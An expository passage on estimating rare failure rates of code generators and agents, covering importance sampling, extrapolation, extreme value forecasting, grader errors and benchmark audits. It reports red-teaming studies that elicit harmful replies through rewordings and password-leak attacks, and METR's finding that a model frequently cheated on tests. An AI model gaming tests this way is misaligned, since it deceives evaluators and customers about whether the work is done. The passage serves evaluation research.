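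Checking a comparison repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If two setups are equally good and a team tests for a difference once at the 5% level, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it tests at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as a result is significant, the chance rises to about 14%. Confidence sequences, a statistical method from the 1960s, allow continuous checking because their intervals are valid at every number of runs simultaneously, but these intervals are wider than ordinary confidence intervals. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) cites a 2021 paper in which Howard and colleagues developed versions with weaker assumptions about the data.

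A team also biases its results if it reads them before deciding which failures to count. Suppose an agent has 20 kinds of serious failure, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. In 1,000 runs, about seven of the 20 kinds won't appear at all. A team that picks one of those seven and reports that it never occurred has learned almost nothing about how often that kind occurs. For 95% confidence across all 20 kinds together, the bound for each has to be about 6/n instead of 3/n, so reaching the same bound takes twice as many runs.

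Excluding runs that seem not to count can also change the result. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measures how repeatable agents' scores are, and finds 39.4% over all runs and 46.1% over only those in which the agent made a genuine attempt. It reports both because selecting runs by their outcome can bias the estimate. A team that wants to exclude server timeouts, for example, should write down the rule before testing and report the excluded runs too, because a user whose job times out still doesn't get a working program.

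## Estimating failures too rare to observe directly

By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 300,000 runs without a failure to show that a generator fails less than once in 100,000 runs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that near-perfect benchmark scores can hide the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability, a hundredfold difference in failures. Measuring that difference directly costs too much for most evaluators.

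Importance sampling and extrapolation need far fewer runs than direct testing, but both depend on assumptions that direct testing doesn't need. Importance sampling draws programs from a generator modified to fail often, then corrects the estimate for the modification. Extrapolation measures the failure rate where failures are common enough to observe and extends the trend to where they are rare.

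### Importance sampling

Let p(y) be the probability that the original generator writes program y, and let h(y) be 1 if that program fails and 0 if it doesn't. A modified generator writes the same program with probability q(y). Multiplying and dividing by q(y) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

failure rate = Σ p(y) × h(y) = Σ q(y) × (p(y) / q(y)) × h(y)

The last expression is an average over programs from the modified generator, so an evaluator can estimate it as follows:

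1. Draw n programs y₁ … yₙ from the modified generator.
2. Test each program.
3. Give each failing program the weight wᵢ = p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ).
4. Add up the weights of the failing programs and divide by n.

estimate = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × h(yᵢ)

The estimate is right on average if the modified generator gives at least some probability to every failing program that the original can write.

The weights are computed from token probabilities. In the date example, the choice after "return" that leads to program E has probability 0.05. Suppose a modified generator raises this to 0.50 and changes nothing before it. E's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.20. The probabilities of the unchanged tokens cancel, so E's weight is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1.

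Suppose a company forbids a certain call, and its generator makes that call in one program out of 10,000. A modified generator makes it in one out of ten. In 500 draws, the modified generator produces about 50 programs with the call, while the original usually produces none (0.05 on average). The average weight of programs with the call is 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. If all their weights are near 0.001, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 13% of that value. Direct sampling would need about 556,000 programs for the same precision.

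The method works much worse when the weights are very unequal. Suppose the original generator makes half of its forbidden calls directly and half through a library. The modified generator makes the direct call in almost 10% of programs but the library call in only 0.01%. A direct call then has a weight of about 0.0005, and a library call has a weight of 0.5.

About 95% of batches of 500 programs contain no library call and give an estimate near 0.00005, half the true rate. Most of the other batches contain one and give an estimate near 0.00105, more than ten times the true rate. The errors cancel over many batches, but the evaluator has only one. That batch will probably contain about 50 hits with almost identical weights, so the estimate will look precise.

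### A test on harmful text

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested importance sampling on harmful text, not code. They used five small open-weight models with safety training: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4. They sent each model 313 harmful requests, and another model judged the replies.

With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

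The modified generator was a copy of each model, altered to produce harmful replies more often. Angell and colleagues ran a pilot on a tenth of the requests to choose an alteration that kept the importance weights stable. With 500 to 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with the reference values. They report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest.

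The evidence is weaker for the lowest rates. A reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears only once, on average, in 10,000 samples. The comparison also leaves out requests whose reference sample contained no harmful reply. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 enters the comparison only if a harmful reply appears by chance, and its reference value is then at least ten times too high.

Rewording a request could change the estimate by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 versions of each of 309 requests, keeping roughly the same meaning. For one request, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 0.19. Direct sampling can't confirm the one-in-a-million estimate, but it supports the general finding that rewording matters. In 100 samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply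 to 11% of a group of original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings.

Choosing the worst of 25 versions exaggerates the effect of an ordinary change in wording. Even so, a developer can't assume that a rare failure's estimated rate under one wording of a coding task holds under another.

### Insecure code

The closest application to software is *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026), a study of generated Python. In its main example, a program checks whether a secret token matches the expected one. An ordinary comparison can take slightly longer when more of the token is right, which helps an attacker guess it. Python has a comparison function that avoids this leak, and the researchers fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B to use it.

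In 2,000 runs each, the original and fine-tuned models typically make no insecure comparisons, so the evaluator can't tell whether the fine-tuning helped. Measuring the failure rates directly took a few hundred thousand runs in total and showed that the fine-tuning had helped.

ALE needs far fewer runs because the fine-tuning itself shows which token probabilities to change. A number called α controls how far the sampling software reverses those changes. The software samples from the fine-tuned model at α = −1 and from the original at α = 0. Above 0, it continues past the original, and insecure comparisons become common. The method has four steps:

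1. Sample some programs at many values of α without testing them, and measure how far the output distribution has moved from the original.
2. Use these measurements to choose a value, α*, at which failures should be common but not yet close to their maximum.
3. Draw 1,024 programs at α* and test them.
4. Use the token probabilities of the failing programs to calculate how quickly failures become rarer as α falls, and extend that trend to the original and fine-tuned models.

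The estimated failure rate at a lower value β is

(failure rate at α*) × exp(s × (β − α*))

where s is the average rate at which the log-probability of a failing program rises with α. In the main example, α* was 4.5 and 124 of the 1,024 programs failed, a rate of 0.121. If s were 1.6 (an invented value), the estimate for the fine-tuned model would be 0.121 × exp(−1.6 × 5.5), or about 1.8 in 100,000. With a slope 10% steeper, it would be about 0.8 in 100,000, so a small error in the slope matters a great deal over such a distance.

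The same 1,024 programs also provide an importance-sampling estimate, which doesn't need the trend to be a straight line. Reichherzer and colleagues compared both estimates with direct counts for 41 combinations of coding task and model version. Extrapolation came within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 of them.

Importance sampling also worked well on single expressions, where the failure takes one form. On complete functions, which can fail in several ways, the two methods sometimes disagreed widely. The next table shows five of the twelve function cases. A ratio of 1 means the estimate equals the direct count. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved during fine-tuning. Coverage is the share of directly counted failures whose program also appeared among the modified generator's failures.

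| Function and checkpoint | Direct failure rate per 100,000 | Extrapolation ratio | Importance-sampling ratio | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, later | 12 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| File conversion, step 8 | 10 | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| File conversion, step 9 | 8 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| Encryption, earlier | 390 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| Text pattern, later | 19 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |

Importance sampling was accurate when coverage was high and off by factors of 11 to 77 when coverage was low. In both file-conversion cases, the directly counted failures were programs that read the file safely but failed the security test for another reason. Reversing the fine-tuning mainly brings back unsafe file reading, which probably explains the low coverage. An evaluator can't check coverage in advance, because calculating it requires the direct counts that importance sampling is supposed to replace.

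Making failures even more common doesn't solve this. When Reichherzer and colleagues set α 3 above the chosen value on the single expressions, the median error was a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. At a milder setting, 99.1% of that estimate had come from a single program, which was missing from the new batch.

Extrapolation also fails if the starting point is too extreme. On another function, 698 of 1,024 programs failed, and the extrapolated rates would have been 10.8 and 71 times too high. ALE gives no estimate in such cases, but the researchers added that rule after collecting the direct counts for this function. They also chose the functions by hand and tested only one model.

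A simpler form of extrapolation tests programs at several values of α and fits a line to the failure rates. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, used this kind of method to predict rare harmful behaviour in Qwen 3 4B. Reichherzer and colleagues compared a four-point line with ALE on the same number of tested programs and found median errors of 2.11 for the line and 1.35 for ALE.

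### The worst of n tasks

The estimates so far concern one prompt at a time, but a deployed generator receives many tasks with different failure probabilities. Let F(τ) be the share of tasks whose failure probability is at most τ. If n tasks are independent draws from the same population, the chance that the riskiest one exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 99.9% of tasks have a failure probability of at most 0.01, the chance that at least one of 1,000 tasks exceeds 0.01 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

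This differs from the chance that something fails, because a task with a failure probability of 0.02 usually succeeds. Conversely, at least one failure can be likely across many tasks that are each low-risk.

The formula can be badly wrong when tasks are dependent. If the 1,000 tasks consist of ten groups of 100 near-copies, the chance that any task exceeds 0.01 is only about 1%, but if one does, so do the other 99 in its group. If an attacker rewords each request after seeing the last reply, the formula instead underestimates the risk, because later requests are riskier than independent draws.

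Angell and colleagues tested the formula on their 7,725 rewordings, using 30% of them to predict the highest risks among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the researchers appear to have split the rewordings at random, so most requests would have had versions in both groups. That is an easier test than predicting the risk of entirely new requests.

If F comes only from the observed tasks, the formula also can't predict risks higher than any in the evaluation. An evaluator who has measured 1,000 tasks needs a way to extend F beyond the riskiest of them.

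### Forecasting from the highest scores

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, offers a way to do this. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three families of curves, called Gumbel, Fréchet and Weibull. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assume that the Gumbel family applies to failure probabilities after a suitable conversion. Their method works like this:

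1. Estimate the failure probability p of each query in the evaluation.
2. Convert it into a failure score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, calculate the share of queries that score at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives the score −(ln n + b) / a, and convert that score back into a probability.

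The result is a forecast of the highest failure probability among n queries. Suppose that, in an evaluation of 1,000 coding tasks, one task in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The corresponding scores are −2.63 and −2.22. If the scores follow a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of tasks reduces the size of the exponent by the same proportion, here by one third, from 6 to 4. The forecast for the riskiest of 10,000 tasks is therefore 10^−2.67, or about 0.002. It rises to about 0.017 for 100,000 tasks and 0.065 for a million.

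Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly used the probability of one specific harmful answer as the failure probability.

They compared the forecasts with a log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so the many ordinary queries largely determine the shape of the tail. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

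| What they forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen failure probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line was clearly better, but its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the highest failure probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The line underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

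In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, but repeated sampling can detect only fairly common failures, which leaves less room for large errors. A team that uses a hosted code generator could do something similar, since the method doesn't need token probabilities. But if 100 runs per task produce no failures on any task, there are no scores to fit.

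According to Jones and colleagues, the closest earlier work is Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). It covers a narrower problem, in which the model always picks its most probable next token and all the randomness comes from the prompt. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random prompt leads to a particular rare token. They compared importance sampling, which searches for prompts that produce the token, with extrapolation from curves fitted to the model's logits. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both beat direct sampling.

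Extrapolation may still be useful when a search fails to find inputs that make a system behave badly. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that don't have to find such inputs, because there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

### When the tail changes shape

A forecast from the highest scores assumes that the straight line continues well beyond the evaluation and that the evaluation includes the kinds of tasks that will be riskiest in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how the forecast goes wrong when either assumption fails. The forecast is too low if the highest scores rise faster than the line, and too high if they rise more slowly.

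The error can be much larger if the evaluation misses a kind of task. In the coding example, suppose that one task in 50,000 involves an old database format and has a failure probability of 0.3. An evaluation of 1,000 tasks has a 98% chance of including no such task, in which case the forecast for 100,000 tasks stays at 0.017. Those 100,000 tasks would include about two with the old format, so the true highest failure probability would probably be about 18 times the forecast.

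Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts that a dataset labels as toxic. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

One proposed method changes the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. During training, it repeatedly splits a large set of tasks into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, forecasts the highest deployment scores from the evaluation set, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error.

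A model can also become more predictable because it has become more dangerous. In one version of the experiment, forecasts improved, but the highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore uses only adjustments that would lower a task's own risk score.

In the main language-model test, users tried to make a model reveal a password. Strong attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a set of 44 evaluation prompts had an 87% chance of containing none, while a set of 891 deployment prompts had a 94% chance of containing at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords. Ordinary safety training and a correction to the forecast each reduced the error by less than a factor of 6. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

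Training included the strong kind of attack, so the password result doesn't show that the method works for kinds of failure left out of it. The risk score also covered only the first token of the reply, so training could have moved the leak to a later token. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, and the trained model never did. A model with ordinary safety training didn't leak it either, so the new method's main advantage was the better forecast.

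### Complete runs of coding agents

No published study appears to have used importance sampling or extreme value forecasting to estimate rare failure rates over complete runs of a coding agent. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) cites the risk of an agent deleting a database as motivation, but its tests used two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, and measured events in ordinary text, such as whether particular tokens appear.

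The method trains a modified model to produce the event more often while keeping the weights stable, and it doesn't need examples of the event. For token events with probabilities below one in ten million, it needed on average over 800 times less computation than direct sampling, including training. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, about 95% of repeated estimates for such rare events fell within a factor of 16 of the true value, on average.

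Long runs make importance sampling much harder because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. Suppose the modified generator changes each token's probability by about 5%, up or down, independently of the other tokens. When failures are 100 tokens long, their weights stay fairly equal, and 500 failures provide as much information as about 390 equally weighted ones. At 1,000 tokens, they provide as much as about 41. At 10,000 tokens, which an agent can easily reach, one failure usually dominates the estimate.

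Tool results don't add to this problem if the tools respond the same way to both generators, because their probabilities cancel. Angell and colleagues limit the spread of weights in short replies by letting the modified model write only the opening and then switching back to the original. An evaluator could do something similar for an agent by modifying only a few important choices, such as which command to run, but would have to know which choices lead to failure and could easily miss some.

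Importance sampling over an agent's choices also requires the probability of every token under both generators, including any hidden reasoning. A model's developer can calculate these probabilities, as can anyone with an open-weight model, but a customer of a hosted agent usually can't. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation, so a coding agent modified to delete databases should have access only to disposable copies.

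A customer of a hosted agent can still apply importance sampling to the choice of tasks, because that requires knowing only how often each kind of task occurs. Suppose that 1% of a company's tasks involve a database, and the agent deletes data in one of every 1,000 such runs, or one in 100,000 runs overall. The company makes 20,000 test runs, half of them on database tasks. It can expect about ten deletions, compared with 0.2 in an ordinary sample of the same size. Each deletion is weighted by the database tasks' usual share divided by their share of the test, 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 10 × 0.02 / 20,000, or 1 in 100,000.

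The other tasks make up 99% of real use but only half of the test, so a deletion on one of them has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. One such deletion would raise the estimate to about 11 in 100,000. If deletions on those tasks are rare, the company will probably see none and report a rate that is too low.

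## How graders and task sets distort estimates of rare failures

Every method so far assumes that the evaluator knows which runs failed. In practice, a test suite, a security tool, a language model or a person grades the runs, and all of these graders make mistakes. An estimate also covers only the tasks in the test and the system as it was when tested. Errors too small to matter for an average can be many times larger than a rare failure rate.

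### When most flags are false

Suppose 0.1% of a generator's programs fail. The grader flags all of them, but it also flags 1% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 programs, it flags the 10 that fail and about 100 that don't. The flag rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the failure rate, and about nine in ten flags are false. If 20% of programs failed, the same grader would flag 20.8%, and only one flag in 26 would be false.

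Simple algebra can correct for this. The flag rate is the failure rate times the detection rate (the share of failing programs that the grader flags), plus the share of good programs times the false-alarm rate (the share of good programs that it flags). Solving for the failure rate gives

failure rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The formula is exact, but for rare failures it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The table shows the result for a flag rate of 1.1% and a detection rate of 100%.

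| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.30% |
| 0.9% | 0.20% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | 0 |
| 1.2% | −0.10%, which is impossible |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the grader's false-alarm rate can double the corrected failure rate or reduce it to zero. An error in the detection rate changes it much less. If the grader actually catches only 80% of failures, the corrected rate is 0.13% instead of 0.10%.

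Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely enough takes a very large number of programs known to be good. If an evaluator tests the grader on 1,000 of them and it flags 10, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected failure rate could then be anything from zero to 0.6%. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within 0.02 percentage points would take about 950,000 good programs.

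Importance sampling doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. In the earlier example, a modified generator made a forbidden call in one program out of ten, and 500 draws gave the correct estimate of 1 in 10,000. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of the other 450 programs, those four or five false alarms each have a weight of about 1.1, because ordinary programs are about as common in the original generator's output as in the modified one's. The estimate rises to about 1 in 100, a hundred times too high.

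Having a careful person check every flag usually takes less work. In the first example, that means reading 110 programs to find the 10 real failures. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find any failures the grader missed. If the grader missed two, a random sample of 500 unflagged programs would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. The evaluator can plant programs with known bugs to measure the grader's detection rate, but that rate applies only to the kinds of bug planted.

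### Tests that reject correct code

As models improve, real failures become rarer, so grader mistakes make up a larger share of recorded failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 problems. The company's o3 model had not consistently solved these problems over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found.

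The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test imports a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that were difficult for o3. But the 82 problems with faulty tests are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the best score at the time, 80.9%, left 19.1% unsolved. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%.

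Models did pass some of these tests, though, partly by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it recalled from a project's release notes a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't clearly ask for. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, and all three reproduced parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions. A score on this benchmark can therefore be too low because of the tests and too high because of memory, and nobody can tell from the score how much the two errors offset each other.

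OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter marked 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, while engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the tasks are broken. In a separate audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. Unsolvable tasks are a narrower category than broken ones, because a task with weak tests is broken but easy to pass.

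Weak tests are the more serious fault for anyone studying rare failures, because a test that accepts an incomplete fix doesn't produce a failure that someone may investigate, as a test that rejects good code does. The engineers found weak tests in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review found them in only 4.1%. Copying also causes false passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

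### Code that passes but can't be merged

Even a sound test suite checks only part of what a project needs. METR's *Research Update* compares test results with manual review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original author's tests in 38% of runs, but METR reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and found none ready to merge.

The gap between 38% and zero is large, but only four of the 15 changes had passed the tests. Even if half of all passing changes were mergeable, a sample of four would include no mergeable ones about 6% of the time. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a mistake in its main function. METR roughly estimates that a passing change needed another 26 minutes of human work, about a third of the time the original author spent on the task.

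A larger follow-up found a smaller gap. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) concludes that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback.

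A benchmark can miss half of all failures if failure means code that a maintainer would reject. Many of these missed failures are mild, since missing documentation takes minutes to fix. The comparison is better evidence of how often agents' code needs repair than of how often it causes a disaster.

### How to score cheating

METR (2026) ran into a different grading problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. R&D World gives the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, under three scoring rules:

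| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The model did the same work in all three rows, and the labels alone changed the result by a factor of about 24. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that discarding the cheating runs also removed data from some of the most informative tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

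The right label depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A program that games the tests is a failure for a customer who asked for a working one, so METR's usual rule is sensible for estimating reliability. It is less suitable for estimating what the model could do if it tried to solve the task honestly, because a run that took a shortcut provides little evidence of that. Cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success under the usual rule.

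### Graders that disagree

A language model grader can give different verdicts on the same program. Luu's *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* examines Senior SWE-Bench, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether a solution is "tasteful". Luu had an agent regrade the same solutions ten times each, and the verdict differed from the official one 23% of the time. When GPT-5.6 Sol regraded them, the number judged tasteful fell by more than half.

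The benchmark also fails any solution that is at least twice as long as the reference. For one task with a 61-line reference, a 121-line solution passed, but a 122-line solution would have failed. On a task with a one-line fix, Opus 4.7 failed after writing what looks to Luu like the same fix as the reference, spread over several lines. Noise of this size makes it hard to compare two models and makes any estimate of a 0.1% failure rate meaningless.

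Conventional security tools are more repeatable, but they can disagree with each other almost completely. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) checked 8,918 C++ programs written for 851 programming-contest tasks. People wrote 1,695 of them. The other 7,223 were the usable programs from three open-weight models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B), which each attempted every task three times. The table compares three kinds of check.

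| Check | Generated programs flagged | Human programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis with cppcheck, which reads the code without running it | 38% | 45% |
| Sanitizers, which detect memory and arithmetic errors while a program runs | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Model checker, which searches for inputs that cause an error | 57% | 60% |

The model checker's row covers only the 40% of programs for which it returned a verdict. Among the programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and the model checker flagged 1,280, but only 120 were flagged by both.

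A sanitizer reports errors that occur while a program runs, so false alarms are very rare, but it detects only errors that the test inputs trigger. The 9.3% figure counts programs with no test inputs as clean, and among generated programs that ran a test, the rate is 15.5%. The model checker covers every possible input, including ones that the task rules out, such as a list with a negative number of items. It also follows each loop for only ten iterations, so it passed a program whose counter overflows after two billion.

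The sanitizer results are therefore the best evidence that these models write less safe code than people do. After adjusting for task and the number of tests each program passed, Mahmud and colleagues estimated that the odds of a runtime error were 2.15 times as high for the models' code as for human code (interval 1.52 to 3.03). They make no claim about larger commercial models.

### Whether security defects recur

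Mahmud and colleagues also used the three attempts per task to check whether the defects are stable. Across the three sets of programs, the sanitizers flagged 8.2% to 8.9% of Gemma's programs, 8.5% to 10.3% of Llama's and 9.5% to 10.0% of Qwen's. The researchers conclude that the higher defect rate comes from the models, not from chance in sampling.

That conclusion is reasonable for the overall rate, but it doesn't mean the same tasks fail each time. A model could write a defective program for the same 9% of tasks in every set, or for a different 9% each time, and the totals would look equally stable. Even if every program had an independent 9% chance of a defect, the highest and lowest defect rates among three sets of about 700 compiled programs would typically differ by nearly two percentage points.

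Comparing the three programs for each task would show whether defects occur at random or depend on the task, and so whether retrying is likely to help. Suppose, as a rough example, that a model has a defect rate of 15.5% on the 560 tasks with tests. All three programs would be defective on about two tasks if defects occur at random, and on about 87 if they depend entirely on the task. The released data include a result for every program, so other researchers could make this comparison.

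### The choice of tasks

Even a perfect grader would measure performance only on the tasks it grades. Luu's later figures weaken his claim in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that replacing a few tasks could reverse the ranking on DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 scored 67% and Opus 4.8 scored 54% on 113 tasks with four runs each. GPT-5.5 did better on 57 tasks, Opus on 22, and they tied on 34.

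A gap of 13 points equals about 15 tasks. Replacing a task that only GPT-5.5 solves with one that only Opus solves narrows the gap by two tasks, so a reversal would take about eight replacements of this kind, which is the most favourable to Opus. Two equally good models would also be very unlikely to split 57 to 22. GPT-5.5 therefore seems better at tasks of this kind.

Luu's stronger objection is that a given developer may not have tasks like these. Only four of the 79 tasks with different scores use Rust, the only language in the set that he often has agents work in, and only one of those four resembles anything he had done in the past year. The choice of tasks matters even more for rare failures. If a dangerous situation arises in 1% of real tasks, a random sample of 113 tasks has a 32% chance of including no such task.

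### Neighbouring versions of a solved task

An evaluator can look for failures on tasks similar to those a model already solves. In *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson wrote 60 question templates with blanks for numbers or characters. One asks for a function that adds the even numbers in a list from one position to another. Filling in different positions gives a neighbourhood of 100 questions that should be equally difficult. Unlike rewordings of a single question, these questions each ask for a different program.

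The researchers, from Imperial College London, gave 22 models all 6,000 questions five times at each of two temperature settings, which produced 1.32 million answers. They graded each answer using fixed tests and a comparison with a correct solution on random inputs. The best models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a median accuracy above 95% per neighbourhood. But each did unusually badly on 9 to 14 of the 60 neighbourhoods, and many neighbourhoods were only partly solved.

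The models are old and the questions are small exercises, so the size of the gaps won't carry over to current agents, but the method will. If a model always solves 99 versions of a question and always fails the hundredth, an evaluator who picks one version at random will miss the failure 99% of the time, however often they rerun that version. Running each version once will always find it.

Building such a test carefully is also harder than it looks. When two experienced programmers tried one question from every template, their answers led the researchers to reword ten templates and correct ten of the 60 graders.

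### Benchmark tasks and deployed work

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that each SWE-bench task comes from a clearly written problem report with a fix that the project accepted. In real work, developers also ask agents to design interfaces, upgrade libraries and choose between structures, where several answers are acceptable and no reference solution exists. METR's 18 tasks had a similar bias because METR chose only those whose original author had written tests.

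Gorinova and colleagues cite data on 456,000 pull requests by agents. Projects accepted 35% to 64% of them, while benchmark scores are above 70%. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks and agents differ, and a project may reject a correct change that it doesn't want. The researchers also work at Tessl, which has built its own harness. Still, the data come from live projects, and having a change accepted is closer to what a user needs than passing a hidden test.

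The mix of tasks can affect the rate of a rare failure more than their average difficulty does. Suppose an agent destroys data in 1 of every 100 database migrations and 1 of every 100,000 other tasks. If migrations make up 1% of the work, the overall rate is about 11 in 100,000. If the agent becomes popular with database administrators and migrations rise to 10%, the rate rises roughly ninefold, to about 101 in 100,000, even though the agent hasn't changed.

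### When an estimate expires

An estimate of a failure rate applies only to the model and harness used to measure it. Gorinova and colleagues list results for nine harnesses that all use Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. Success rates range from 58.0% to 79.8%, so the failure rate with one harness could be twice the rate with another. These failures are common, and rare ones may not change by the same factor or even in the same direction.

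Frequent model updates limit how low a failure rate a team can establish from its own records. A team that makes 100 runs a day and replaces the model every month can collect about 3,000 runs per version. Even if none of them fails, the team can claim only a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. Combining runs from several versions gives a larger sample but assumes that the newest version is no worse than the older ones, which is what the team wants to find out.

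### Staged release and incident records

A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first, so the company can watch for failures and stop before everyone has it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes one in which a small group of trusted partners got the models before general release, at the US government's request. Luu recommends something similar for agent-written code, with logs, performance data and support tickets as feedback.

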